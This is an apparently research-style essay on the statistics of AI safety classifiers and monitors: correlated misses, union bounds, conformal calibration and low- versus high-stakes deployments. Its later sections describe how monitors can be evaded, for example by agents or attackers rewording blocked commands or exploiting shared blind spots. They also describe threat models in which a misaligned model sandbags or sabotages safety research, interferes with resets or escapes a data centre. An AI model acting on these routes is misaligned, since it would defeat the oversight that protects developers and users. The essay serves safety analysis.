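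Whether an uneven classifier produces clustered misses depends on the agent's work as well as on the classifier. For example, a classifier might miss 10% of dangerous database commands and nothing else, while the agent issues an average of ten such commands a month. If the agent issues exactly ten every month, the expected number of misses is one a month and the chance of any miss in a given month is 65%, slightly higher than if all 1,000 unsafe actions had an equal miss rate. If the agent instead issues all of these commands during a migration that occupies one month in 100, with 1,000 of them in that month, the expected number is still one a month, but the chance of any miss in a given month is 1%.

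An agent may also attempt the same goal repeatedly. If the classifier always returns the same verdict on the same input, ten identical attempts all get through or all fail, so the chance of any miss is no higher than for one attempt. If the verdict varies from run to run, or the agent rewords its command, the attempts are partly independent, and each one can raise the chance of a miss.

The best data on repeated attempts come from models that answer questions rather than classifiers that check actions. Across the four models that Angell and colleagues tested besides Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, tied with Llama-3.1-8B on single answers, but after 10,000 tries it had given at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests, against 74.0% for Llama, a difference that a test with one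 attempt per request could not have shown.

The risk varied greatly between requests and between wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A few tries with that rewording would probably have produced a harmful answer, while ten thousand tries with the original almost certainly would not have.

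A classifier built on a language model may be similarly sensitive to wording, although these experiments don't test that. If it is, a developer who tests each dangerous command in only one form will get a miss rate that poorly predicts how often a blocked command gets through when an agent keeps rephrasing it.

### Many copies, and models that make the same mistakes

When a company runs one classifier for all its customers, they all share its blind spots. If the classifier can't correctly judge commands for a new command-line tool, every customer whose agent uses that tool is exposed in the same week. Each customer's chance of a miss may be small, but the company's total number of misses can still go from nearly zero to thousands, much as in the last row of the table.

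Different models largely make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items on how one sentence relates to another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, for an average of 2.9 wrong answers per item. If the errors had been independent, at least one model would have been wrong on 97% of the items, but the actual figure was 71%. Items with at least one error had 4.1 wrong answers on average, compared with 3.0 under independence. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if errors were independent.

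The clustering equation applies to these real data, with models in place of actions and items in place of months. Some of the clustering must come from items that are hard or ambiguous for everyone. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will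 be less useful as checks on one another.

### Checks that fail together on the same action

Correlation between misses on different actions lowers the chance of any miss, while correlation between checks on the same action raises it. When several checks examine every action and any one of them can block it, a miss requires all of them to fail. If they tend to fail on the same actions, the system's miss rate and expected number of misses both rise.

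Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language-model judges on 560 agent actions that a good check should block. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. They both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Out of 1,000 unsafe actions, the expected number that get past both judges is therefore about 52 instead of 11. The chance that at least one of ten unsafe actions gets past both is 41% instead of 10%, if errors are independent between actions.

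Yang got much better results by pairing one of the judges with 174 fixed rules that match dangerous patterns in the text of an action. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than the judge did, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. A weaker check that fails for different reasons can therefore add more than a stronger one that resembles the existing check. These figures count referring an action to a human as catching it. The mixed pair's advantage shrank on a third-party set of actions where every check missed most cases. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write commands that none of them match.

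Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the same concern about the methods developers use to make AI systems safe in the first place. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. To see which case is closer to reality, they checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as an AI system learning early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals.

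Three techniques that fit easily into current training share most of their weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Dung and Mai judge that five of the seven conditions would defeat all three. Their assessment, which they call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments. It gives a reason to look for shared failures, but it doesn't provide a correlation to use in a formula.

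An agent and its classifier could also fail together. If both depend on similar training, the conditions that make the agent attempt more unsafe actions may also make the classifier miss a larger share of them. The expected number of misses is then larger than the average m times the average ε. Suppose that in 99 months out of 100 the agent attempts 10 unsafe actions and the classifier misses 1 in 1,000, while in the remaining month the agent attempts 10,000 and the classifier misses 10%. Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.22 expected misses a month, but the true figure is about 10, almost entirely because of the one bad month. Unlike in the earlier cases, ignoring the dependence here understates the expected number of misses, by a factor of about 46.

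### How far the union bound can overshoot

Robotics has the clearest measurements of how ignoring clustering affects a safety calculation. A robot drifts a little from its planned path, so at each point it has some probability of hitting an obstacle. Planners often add these probabilities and use the sum, called the union bound, as the risk for the whole path.

*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) compared that sum with the collision rate in detailed simulations. For one set of obstacles, the true risk was 1.01% on average and the sum was 22.67%. The formula for independent events was only slightly closer, at 20.35%. Both overestimate the risk because a robot that has drifted into a wall at one point is very likely still in the wall at the next. By the clustering equation, a run with a collision has collisions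 at about 22 of the path's roughly 100 points. This figure is approximate because the probabilities at the individual points are estimates.

Placing more points along the same path makes the sum grow without limit, but the robot's real risk hardly changes. The expected number of misses has a similar weakness, because an agent that uploads a private database in 50 pieces instead of with one command can cause 50 misses instead of one, for the same harm. A limit on the expected number therefore means little until the developer specifies what counts as one action.

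Part of the overshoot is avoidable for anyone who knows how often neighbouring events happen together. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, tested several refinements of the union bound on 100 simulated paths. The plain union bound had a mean absolute error of 41%. A bound by the statistician David Hunter, which subtracts the probabilities that selected pairs of events both happen, cut this to 9%. A quicker version that uses only consecutive pairs had an error of 10%. For an agent, the quicker version would be

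P(N ≥ 1) ≤ sum of P(miss on action t) − sum of P(misses on both action t − 1 and action t)

In the table's third row, where misses come in groups of 100, the first sum is 10, which is too large to be a useful limit on a probability. If the actions in each group are consecutive, the second sum is about 9.9. Subtracting it from the first sum limits the chance of any miss to 9.9%, close to the true 9.6%.

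The second sum is hard to obtain for a classifier. Robot planners can calculate it from a physical model of the robot's motion, but a classifier's developer has no such model and would have to estimate from test data how often two consecutive unsafe actions both get through. Misses are rare in that data, and the agent may behave differently in use. Overestimating this overlap would make the limit too low, and therefore unsafe.

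The plain union bound avoids this risk, but it can be too cautious. Janson and colleagues note that a planner that overestimates the chance of collision may send the robot on a long detour or find no acceptable route at all. Similarly, a developer who uses the union bound to keep the chance of any miss below 1% over 1,000 unsafe actions needs a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, even if misses cluster so strongly that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. To reach the lower rate, the developer has to set a much lower threshold, which blocks many more safe actions.

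## What do methods for calibrating a classifier's threshold guarantee?

Calibration methods are statistical rules for deciding how many of the n calibration actions a threshold may let through. The rules in common use all limit the miss rate, either on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected or in all but a small fraction of those sets. Neither kind of rule directly limits the chance of at least one miss, but a developer who knows m, the number of unsafe actions to come, can derive such a limit from either.

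### Exchangeability

All of these methods assume that the calibration actions resemble the ones the classifier will face later. The weakest form of this assumption is exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering its members leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Under exchangeability, if someone shuffled the calibration actions together with next month's unsafe actions, nobody could use the scores to tell which were which.

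Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but actions can also be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose the classifier's scores are all too low this year by the same unknown amount. The scores are then correlated, but they are still exchangeable as long as the calibration scores have the same error.

Under exchangeability and with no ties, a new action is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance that it scores lower than every calibration action is 1/(n + 1). Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, bases its guarantees on this fact.

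### A limit on the average miss rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a classifier that checks actions, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The developer picks a limit α and uses the highest threshold at which

(calibration misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

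The probability that the classifier misses the next unsafe action is then at most α. For other kinds of loss, the total calibration loss replaces the number of misses, and the largest possible loss, B, replaces the 1.

The extra 1 stands for the new action. If the developer could include that action and pick a threshold that missed at most a share α of all n + 1 actions, exchangeability would make the new action equally likely to be any of them, so its chance of being a miss would be at most α. The developer can't see the new action in advance, so the formula counts it as a miss, which makes the threshold at least as strict as the one the developer would have picked after seeing it.

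With 999 calibration actions and a limit of 5%, the rule allows 49 calibration misses, because (49 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 5%. If the calibration set is too small, even a threshold with no misses breaks the rule, so the system has to block everything. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration actions, so Anthropic's 52 overeager actions would be too few to certify any action at that limit.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the average is over both the calibration data and the new action. But a developer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so the miss rate depends on that one calibration set. By Marques F.'s formula for how the miss rate varies between calibration sets, about 48% of sets in the example above would lead to a miss rate higher than 5%. The developer would need 1,806 calibration actions to have a 95% chance of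 a miss rate within one percentage point of 5%.

The same spread appears in real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut to miss, on average, at most 10% of the polyp pixels in an image. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share it missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but many individual splits must have exceeded it. Some of this spread comes from the limited number of test images.

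### A limit that holds for most calibration sets

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, protect the developer against an unlucky calibration set. For each threshold, their method calculates an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true miss rate exceeds with probability at most δ. The developer then uses the highest threshold whose bound, along with the bounds of all stricter thresholds, is below α. The guarantee is

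P(miss rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over calibration sets. It requires the actions to be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

When the loss is 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact bound from the binomial distribution. A threshold that misses k of n calibration actions passes if a classifier with a miss rate of α would have at most a δ chance of missing k or fewer out of n. With 999 actions and both α and δ at 5%, this allows 38 calibration misses, compared with 49 under conformal risk control. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest general-purpose bound, would allow only 11.

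*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same kind of guarantee by testing hypotheses. The developer lists candidate settings, tests for each one the null hypothesis that its miss rate is above α, and certifies the setting if that hypothesis is rejected. Bonferroni's procedure keeps the guarantee valid for any list by dividing δ equally among the candidates. With 100 candidates, each is tested at level δ/100, which lowers the number of allowed calibration misses in the example from 38 to 28. Alternatively, developers can fix an order in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, test each candidate at the full level δ, and stop at the first hypothesis they can't reject. This allows 38 misses again if the list includes a suitable threshold.

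Learn-Then-Test has the advantage that it doesn't require misses to become rarer as the setting becomes stricter. It can also handle several settings at once, such as separate thresholds for the two stages of a classifier. The method controls a familywise error rate, but the term has a different meaning here than in the earlier comparison with multiple testing, where it was the chance of any miss. Here the family consists of candidate settings, and a false rejection means certifying a setting whose miss rate is too high, so the method limits the chance of that mistake rather than the chance that an unsafe action gets through.

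Phrases like "with high probability" cause the same confusion. The high probability is the probability that the miss rate is within its limit. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, δ is the chance of drawing a bad calibration set. Even if a developer were certain that the miss rate was at most 5%, the classifier could still miss about 50 of the next 1,000 unsafe actions. At that rate, at least one miss would be practically certain if errors were independent. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million would still allow that many misses.

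### When the classifier catches every calibration action

The expected number of misses and the chance of any miss both have simple exact formulas in one case. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score in the calibration set, so the classifier catches all n calibration actions. Then m new unsafe actions arrive, exchangeable with the old ones.

A new action gets through only if it scores below all n calibration actions, which has probability 1/(n + 1). Expected values add, so

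E[N] = m/(n + 1)

For the chance of any miss, rank all n + m scores together. If the lowest belongs to a calibration action, the threshold is at that score and the classifier catches every new action. If the lowest belongs to a new action, that action gets through. Each of the n + m actions is equally likely to have the lowest score, and m of them are new, so

P(N ≥ 1) = m/(n + m)

With 999 calibration actions and 1,000 new ones, the expected number of misses is exactly 1 and the chance of at least one miss is 50%. The earlier example, with a known miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and independent errors, also had one expected miss but a 63% chance of at least one.

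The chance of any miss is lower here because all 1,000 new actions face the same threshold, and that threshold's true miss rate depends on which calibration set was drawn. About 37% of calibration sets lead to a true miss rate above 1 in 1,000, and the rest lead to a lower one, often much lower. Strigini and Wright described this effect for software with an unknown failure rate.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) describes the dependence as a Pólya urn, a model in which drawing one colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw. If the classifier misses the first new action, the chance that it misses the second roughly doubles, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,001. The chance of ten or more misses among the 1,000 actions is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about 1 in 9 million when the miss rate is known and errors are independent.

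A threshold set by a single score is also sensitive to labeling mistakes. If someone mislabels a harmless action as unsafe, its low score may become the threshold, and the system could block much of the agent's ordinary work. Mistakenly leaving an unsafe action out of the set makes the threshold look safer than it is.

### How much data each promise takes

The table shows how many calibration actions a developer needs for 1,000 future unsafe actions, assuming the classifier catches all the calibration actions.

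| Promise for 1,000 unsafe actions | Calibration actions needed |
|---|---|
| Expected number of misses at most 1 | 999 |
| Expected number of misses at most 0.01 | 99,999 |
| Chance of any miss at most 50%, averaged over calibration sets | 1,000 |
| Chance of any miss at most 1%, averaged over calibration sets | 99,000 |
| Chance of any miss at most 1%, for all but 5% of calibration sets | about 298,000 |
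| Chance of any miss at most 1%, derived from a confidence bound with δ = 0.005 | about 1.06 million |

Limiting the chance of any miss to 1% takes about a hundred times as much data as limiting the expected number of misses to 1, mostly because the second target is looser. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 takes slightly more data than limiting the chance of any miss to 1%.

The last row starts from the confidence-bound guarantee. A miss can occur either because the calibration set was bad, which has probability at most δ, or because the classifier misses something even though its miss rate is within the limit α. By the union bound,

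P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ + mα

To keep the total at 1%, the developer can allow 0.005 for each part. With 1,000 unsafe actions, α is then 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. If there are no errors among the n calibration examples, the confidence bound requires (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, so n must be about 1.06 million. An uneven split, with δ near 0.0013, reduces n to about 764,000.

This calculation is very cautious because it treats every bad calibration set as certain to cause a miss and every good one as leaving the miss rate at its limit. After 1.06 million tests without an error, the exact formula gives a 0.09% chance of any miss. The developer, who knows that the classifier caught everything in those tests, can use the exact formula, but a customer who knows only α and δ has to use the cautious calculation.

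Bates and colleagues expect most users to choose a loss-rate limit between 0.1% and 10%, and they estimate that 1,000 to 10,000 calibration examples are enough for that range. With 1,000 unsafe actions, those limits would allow an average of 1 to 100 misses. The limit in the last row of the table is 200 times lower than 0.1%.

### Does a costly violation call for the high-probability method?

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare the two kinds of calibration, conformal risk control and an upper confidence bound, on a monitor for language models. The monitor uses a second model to score the safety of each step of the output as it appears, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the calibrated threshold.

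Most of Schirmer and colleagues' experiments limit false alarms, but an appendix limits missed detections, meaning unsafe outputs on which the monitor never raises an alarm. The test used math problems and counted wrong solutions as unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. Both calibration methods kept missed detections at the target level, but false alarms were frequent when the target was low. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections.

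They suggest that the confidence-bound method may be preferable "when the cost of a single safety violation is high" and there is enough calibration data. This sounds like advice for someone who wants to avoid any miss, so it's worth checking how well the method does that.

If a developer has 2,995 unsafe calibration cases and wants a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, conformal risk control allows one calibration miss, while the confidence-bound method, with δ at 5%, allows none. Over the next 1,000 unsafe cases, the chance of any miss is 44% with the first threshold and 25% with the second. The expected number of misses is 0.67 with the first and 0.33 with the second.

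The advice therefore points in the right direction, but a 25% chance of a miss is too high for someone whom a single miss would ruin. The formal guarantee is weaker still. If a customer knows only that the miss rate is at most 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the best upper bound they can put on the chance of any miss is 65%, even if errors are independent once the threshold is set.

The choice of method also matters less than the choice of limit. Conformal risk control with a limit of 1 in 2,996 instead of 1 in 1,000 would select the same threshold as the confidence-bound method. Neither method accounts for the number of future unsafe cases, so the developer has to choose a limit low enough for that number.

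There is still a good argument for the high-probability guarantee. Gazin and colleagues point out that when a system makes many decisions, a confidence bound on the actual number of errors is more informative than a bound on the average number. A company that calibrates once and serves customers for a year has only one calibration set, so a low average across other possible sets doesn't help if its own set is bad. But for someone who cares only about the total chance of a miss, the averaged figure m/(n + m) already accounts for the risk of a bad calibration set.

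### A limit on harmful actions per proposed step

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed step, and the step runs if its score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to stop, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

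Feng and colleagues set the loss to 1 when the system runs a harmful step and 0 otherwise. The calibration rule therefore limits the average share of proposed steps that are both harmful and executed. They say a 1% limit means that no more than 1% of "autonomous actions" are harmful on average. That is a different quantity if autonomous actions are the steps that run without intervention. If the Guardian holds back half of the proposed steps, the harmful steps that run could be 1% of all proposed steps but 2% of those that run.

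Neither share is the miss rate. In the running example, only 1% of the agent's actions are unsafe, so a system could meet a 1% limit of this kind without checking anything. However, multiplying CORA's measure by the total number of steps gives the expected number of harmful executed steps, and total steps are easier to count than unsafe ones. At the 5% target used in some of CORA's experiments, the guarantee is an average of at most 50 harmful executed steps per 1,000 proposed steps.

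On 150 tasks designed to lead phone agents into harm, CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, slightly higher than the 3.58% for AutoGLM, a phone agent running without the safeguard. But CORA achieved the right outcome on 79.8% of the tasks, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM. Feng and colleagues argue that a low harm rate can mean that an agent stops early or does very little.

### A paper that mixes the two guarantees

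Some recent work credits conformal risk control with a stronger guarantee than it provides. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies when a system that may withhold answers it is unsure about can guarantee a low error rate on those it releases. An appendix describes conformal risk control as keeping the risk within its limit "with high probability" and cites the paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues, but the theorem in that paper limits only the average risk.

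The guarantee is correct for the algorithm Kotte runs, which tests thresholds in a fixed order using confidence bounds. This is a form of Learn-Then-Test under another name. A reader who takes the description at face value might use the original conformal risk control instead. With δ at 10%, as in Kotte's experiments, that reader would expect at most one calibration set in ten to give too high an error rate. In the earlier example with 999 calibration actions, 48% of calibration sets did so under conformal risk control.

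Schirmer and colleagues distinguish the two guarantees and give a formula for each. CORA's formula is also clearly for an average, though the hope expressed in the paper for "provably safe" agents suggests a stronger guarantee than an average provides.

### When actions in one trajectory depend on each other

An agent's actions come in trajectories, the series of steps it takes on one task. If the agent misunderstands the task, it may attempt many similar unsafe actions in a row. A calibration set made from such trajectories contains less information than the same number of independent actions would.

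Suppose a developer collects 99,000 unsafe actions, but they form 990 groups of 100 near-identical commands with the same score. If the classifier catches them all, the formula for exchangeable actions gives a miss rate of about 1 in 99,000. But the sample contains only 990 different cases, so the average miss rate is 1 in 991.

The effect of this grouping on a guarantee for the next 1,000 unsafe actions depends on whether those actions are grouped too. If they form ten groups of 100, the expected number of misses is about 1 instead of 0.01, but the chance of any miss is 10/(990 + 10), which is still 1%. If they are unrelated, the expected number is still about 1, but the chance of any miss rises to 50%. The second case could easily arise when a developer builds a calibration set by generating many variations on a few attacks and the agent later makes varied mistakes. The confidence-bound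 methods fail in the same way, since they would treat 99,000 tests as independent when there were only 990 independent tests.

Feng and colleagues divide their data into blocks to reduce this dependence and keep separate episodes for training, calibration and testing. This prevents near-copies of one step from appearing in both the calibration and the test data. Steps within a calibration trajectory can still depend on each other, so the number of steps can overstate the amount of evidence.

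### Calibrating on whole sequences

A developer can avoid the problem by treating a whole trajectory, or a whole month, as one calibration example. Actions within it may depend on each other in any way, provided the trajectories or months are exchangeable. If the loss is 1 when a month contains any miss, conformal risk control limits the chance of any miss in a month. A limit of 1% requires 99 months of calibration data with no misses. At 1,000 unsafe actions a month, that is 99,000 actions, the same as in the table. The developer doesn't need to estimate m separately, because the calibration months reflect how often the agent attempts something unsafe.

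The same method can limit the expected number of misses if the loss is the number of misses in each trajectory. If a trajectory can contain at most ten unsafe actions, the formula has to allow for ten misses in the new trajectory. Keeping the expected number to 0.01 per trajectory then takes at least 999 trajectories without a miss, whereas keeping the chance of any miss to 1% takes 99. When actions may depend on each other, limiting the expected number can therefore require more trajectories, because the guarantee has to cover the possibility that all the misses occur in the same trajectory.

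What counts as a miss also depends on the unit. Schirmer and colleagues count an unsafe sequence as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any point. In their main experiments on mathematics, both calibration methods flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, which is early enough to stop someone from relying on a bad proof. But if an agent deletes files at step three, an alarm at step ten is too late, even though the sequence would count as detected. A guarantee of a 1% miss rate per sequence therefore doesn't imply a 1% miss rate per action.

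Whole trajectories are also harder to calibrate for because the agent responds to being blocked. Under a stricter threshold, the agent may meet more refusals, try more alternatives and end up with more misses than under a looser one. Conformal risk control requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

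If the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, one repair is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a less cautious version that corrects the average loss instead of each example's loss, but the less cautious version's guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. Learn-Then-Test works even if the loss rises, so it needs no repair. With any of these methods, the developer has to run the agent at each threshold, because old recordings of an agent that nobody blocked can't show how it would have responded to a refusal.

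### When the inputs change

An agent's work changes when users adopt new tools or the developer updates the model, and even a small change can break a strict guarantee. Suppose a developer has calibrated on 99,000 actions without a miss, so that the chance of any miss among 1,000 new unsafe actions is 1%. If 1 in every 1,000 unsafe actions then involves a new tool whose dangerous commands the classifier always misses, the expected number of misses rises from 0.01 to about 1, and the chance of any miss rises to about 64%. A guarantee that the miss rate is at most 5% would barely be affected.

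In general, the miss rate at a fixed threshold can rise by up to the total variation distance between the old and new populations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. In this example the distance is at most 0.001. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the miss rate therefore means little unless the developer can also rule out shifts of around 1 in 100,000, and no test on the old population can rule them out.

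If the developer knows how the mix of actions has changed, conformal risk control can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration actions that have become more common. Feng and colleagues do this for phone apps, estimating each app's weight from how often it appears in calibration and in use. They also cap the weights so that a few examples don't dominate, which makes the correction approximate. Weighting can't correct for kinds of actions that are missing from the calibration set.

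Kotte tested uncorrected thresholds by calibrating them on one dataset and using them on another. The system exceeded its target error rate of 10% among released answers in 14 of 16 runs. A method that kept adjusting the threshold in response to errors also failed in 14. These shifts were severe, since the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions. A more cautious monitor met the target in all 16 runs, but it had to learn the correct answer to every question, including those whose answers it had withheld. For an agent, the operator would have to find out whether every action, blocked or approved, was really unsafe, and would have little need for the classifier if they could do that reliably.

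### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker looks for actions that the classifier will miss, so the attacker's actions are not exchangeable with a calibration set collected beforehand. An agent that keeps rewording a blocked command has a similar effect, even without ill intent.

Angelopoulos and colleagues cover one limited form of attack, in which the attacker can make only changes from a set the developer specifies. The loss for each input is the worst result over that set. For an agent's commands, the developer could list 25 rewordings of each unsafe calibration command and count a miss if any of them would get through. The guarantee then holds on average even if the attacker always picks the most effective of the 25 for each new command. It does not cover rewordings outside the list or kinds of command unlike any in the calibration set.

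## What decides whether harm turns on one miss or on many?

The operators in the earlier comparison ranked the scattered and blind-spot classifiers differently because harm grows with the number of misses differently for each operator. Let h(N) be the total harm that N misses cause in the period the guarantee covers. The shape of h determines which property of N an operator should limit.

### Three shapes of harm

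In this table, c is the harm from one miss and H is the harm from an unacceptable outcome.

| Shape | Harm from N misses | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Step at the first miss | 0 if N is 0, otherwise H | H × P(N ≥ 1) |
| Straight line | c × N | c × E[N] |
| Step at Z misses | 0 if N is below Z, otherwise H | H × P(N ≥ Z) |

Apart from the scale factors H and c, the last column contains the chance of any miss, the expected number of misses and the chance of at least Z misses.

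Real harm is often a mixture of these shapes. If no misses means no harm, the average for any shape is

E[h(N)] = sum over k from 1 to m of [h(k) − h(k − 1)] × P(N ≥ k)

The term in square brackets is the extra harm that the k-th miss adds. A step function for harm puts all the weight on one value of k, while a linear one gives every k the same weight.

Suppose the first miss in a month triggers a $50,000 investigation and each later miss costs $1,000. The scattered classifier and the blind-spot classifier both miss ten unsafe actions a month on average, but the scattered one costs the operator about $59,000 a month and the blind-spot one about $10,500. Since the expected number of misses is the same, the difference comes entirely from the chance of any miss.

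The choice of guarantee therefore implies an assumption about how harm arises. Limiting only the expected number of misses assumes that the first miss does no more harm than the tenth, while limiting only the chance of any miss assumes that every miss after the first adds no harm. Whether either assumption is true depends on factors such as backups, permissions and how often someone reads the logs, so collecting more calibration data can't settle the question.

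### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one in which any small number of an AI system's decisions matters very little. Only the system's average behaviour matters, taken over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) restate Christiano's formal version of the low-stakes condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Here ρ is the most that any one decision can change the value of the outcome, and k is now the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on its mistakes. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano wants this condition because retraining can then keep the total loss small over a long deployment.

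For example, an agent might make 500 decisions a day, each doing at most $200 of damage, and its developers might need a week to notice and correct a new kind of error. Then ρk is 3,500 × $200, or $700,000. If the company can absorb any loss below $10 million, the harm threshold Z is at least 50,000 misses. The agent could not reach that threshold in a week even if every decision were a miss, but it could if correction took 100 days. If a single decision could cost $10 million, the setting would be high-stakes however quickly the developers retrained the agent.

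A setting is also high-stakes if very few misses, though more than one, can cause unacceptable harm. Reversibility enters the definition through ρ, because Christiano measures a decision's effect assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Damage therefore counts for little if later good decisions can repair it, but counts in full if it is permanent. He also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people, since either would prevent correction.

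A "low-stakes" setting can still be dangerous. Christiano warned that AI could do enormous damage even if institutions allowed only slow, small changes. If people could not understand what the systems were doing, the situation could get worse through thousands of small steps that nobody recognised as harmful. In the example above, retraining every week would not help if the developers mistook the agent's errors for good work.

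AI control researchers try to prevent catastrophe even if AI systems try to cause one. They sort threats in the same way, into high-stakes (or concentrated) and low-stakes (or diffuse). Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* describes a spectrum between the two.

### How a developer can make a setting low-stakes

Buhl and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, use the distinction in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking data. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and does one to two weeks of human work in that time. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

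The harm threshold Z is a number of individually bad actions by the agent. Successful sabotage should take many bad actions, because a false paper would have to pass repeated checks before anyone used it. The safety case therefore depends on keeping the agent's error rate low enough that it takes fewer than Z bad actions in a single run.

Nobody knows which errors would escape the checks, so Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent chooses its bad actions as skilfully as a determined saboteur. Z is therefore the number of well-chosen bad actions needed to cause the harm, which could be much smaller than the number of random mistakes needed.

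The resets keep errors from adding up across runs. If Z were 50 and the agent took five bad actions per run, a single run would fall far short of the threshold, but ten linked runs would reach it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets. Separate copies might also coordinate without communicating, since they are the same model and may arrive at the same plan. Further training could lower Z by enabling the agent to do the same damage in fewer steps.

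The same deployment can have a different Z for each threat. Buhl and colleagues analyse only research sabotage, but they also list two other threats: malicious code hidden in the agent's output and the agent's escape from the data centre. An escape might take far fewer bad actions than a convincing false paper. Buhl and colleagues expect the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

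### Diffuse and targeted threats in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic includes both kinds of harm in its reports on what its own models might do. Its February 2026 report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could contribute to a catastrophe. Pathway 1 is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which the model quietly does less than its best across a great deal of work. Pathway 2 is targeted sabotage of the same research, in which the model deliberately spoils particular pieces of work. Anthropic kept both in its April update and renamed the second "targeted undermining".

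The newest edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, covers all eight pathways under the heading "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", where "high-stakes" refers to how bad the eventual outcome could be. The heading includes diffuse sandbagging, even though this is a low-stakes threat in Christiano's sense, because it takes many poor pieces of work to do serious damage.

Anthropic makes separate arguments about three groups of threats from using its models inside the company: reversible threats other than diffuse sandbagging, diffuse sandbagging, and irreversible threats. For the reversible threats, it argues that a model would need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, monitoring would probably catch at least one, and the company could then step in.

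This argument depends heavily on how many attempts a catastrophe takes. If it takes 20 and monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 98.8%, assuming independence. If one attempt is enough, the chance is 20%. It is also 20% if all 20 attempts exploit the same blind spot, so that monitoring catches either all of them or none. If the harm is irreversible, catching an attempt after it has succeeded is too late.

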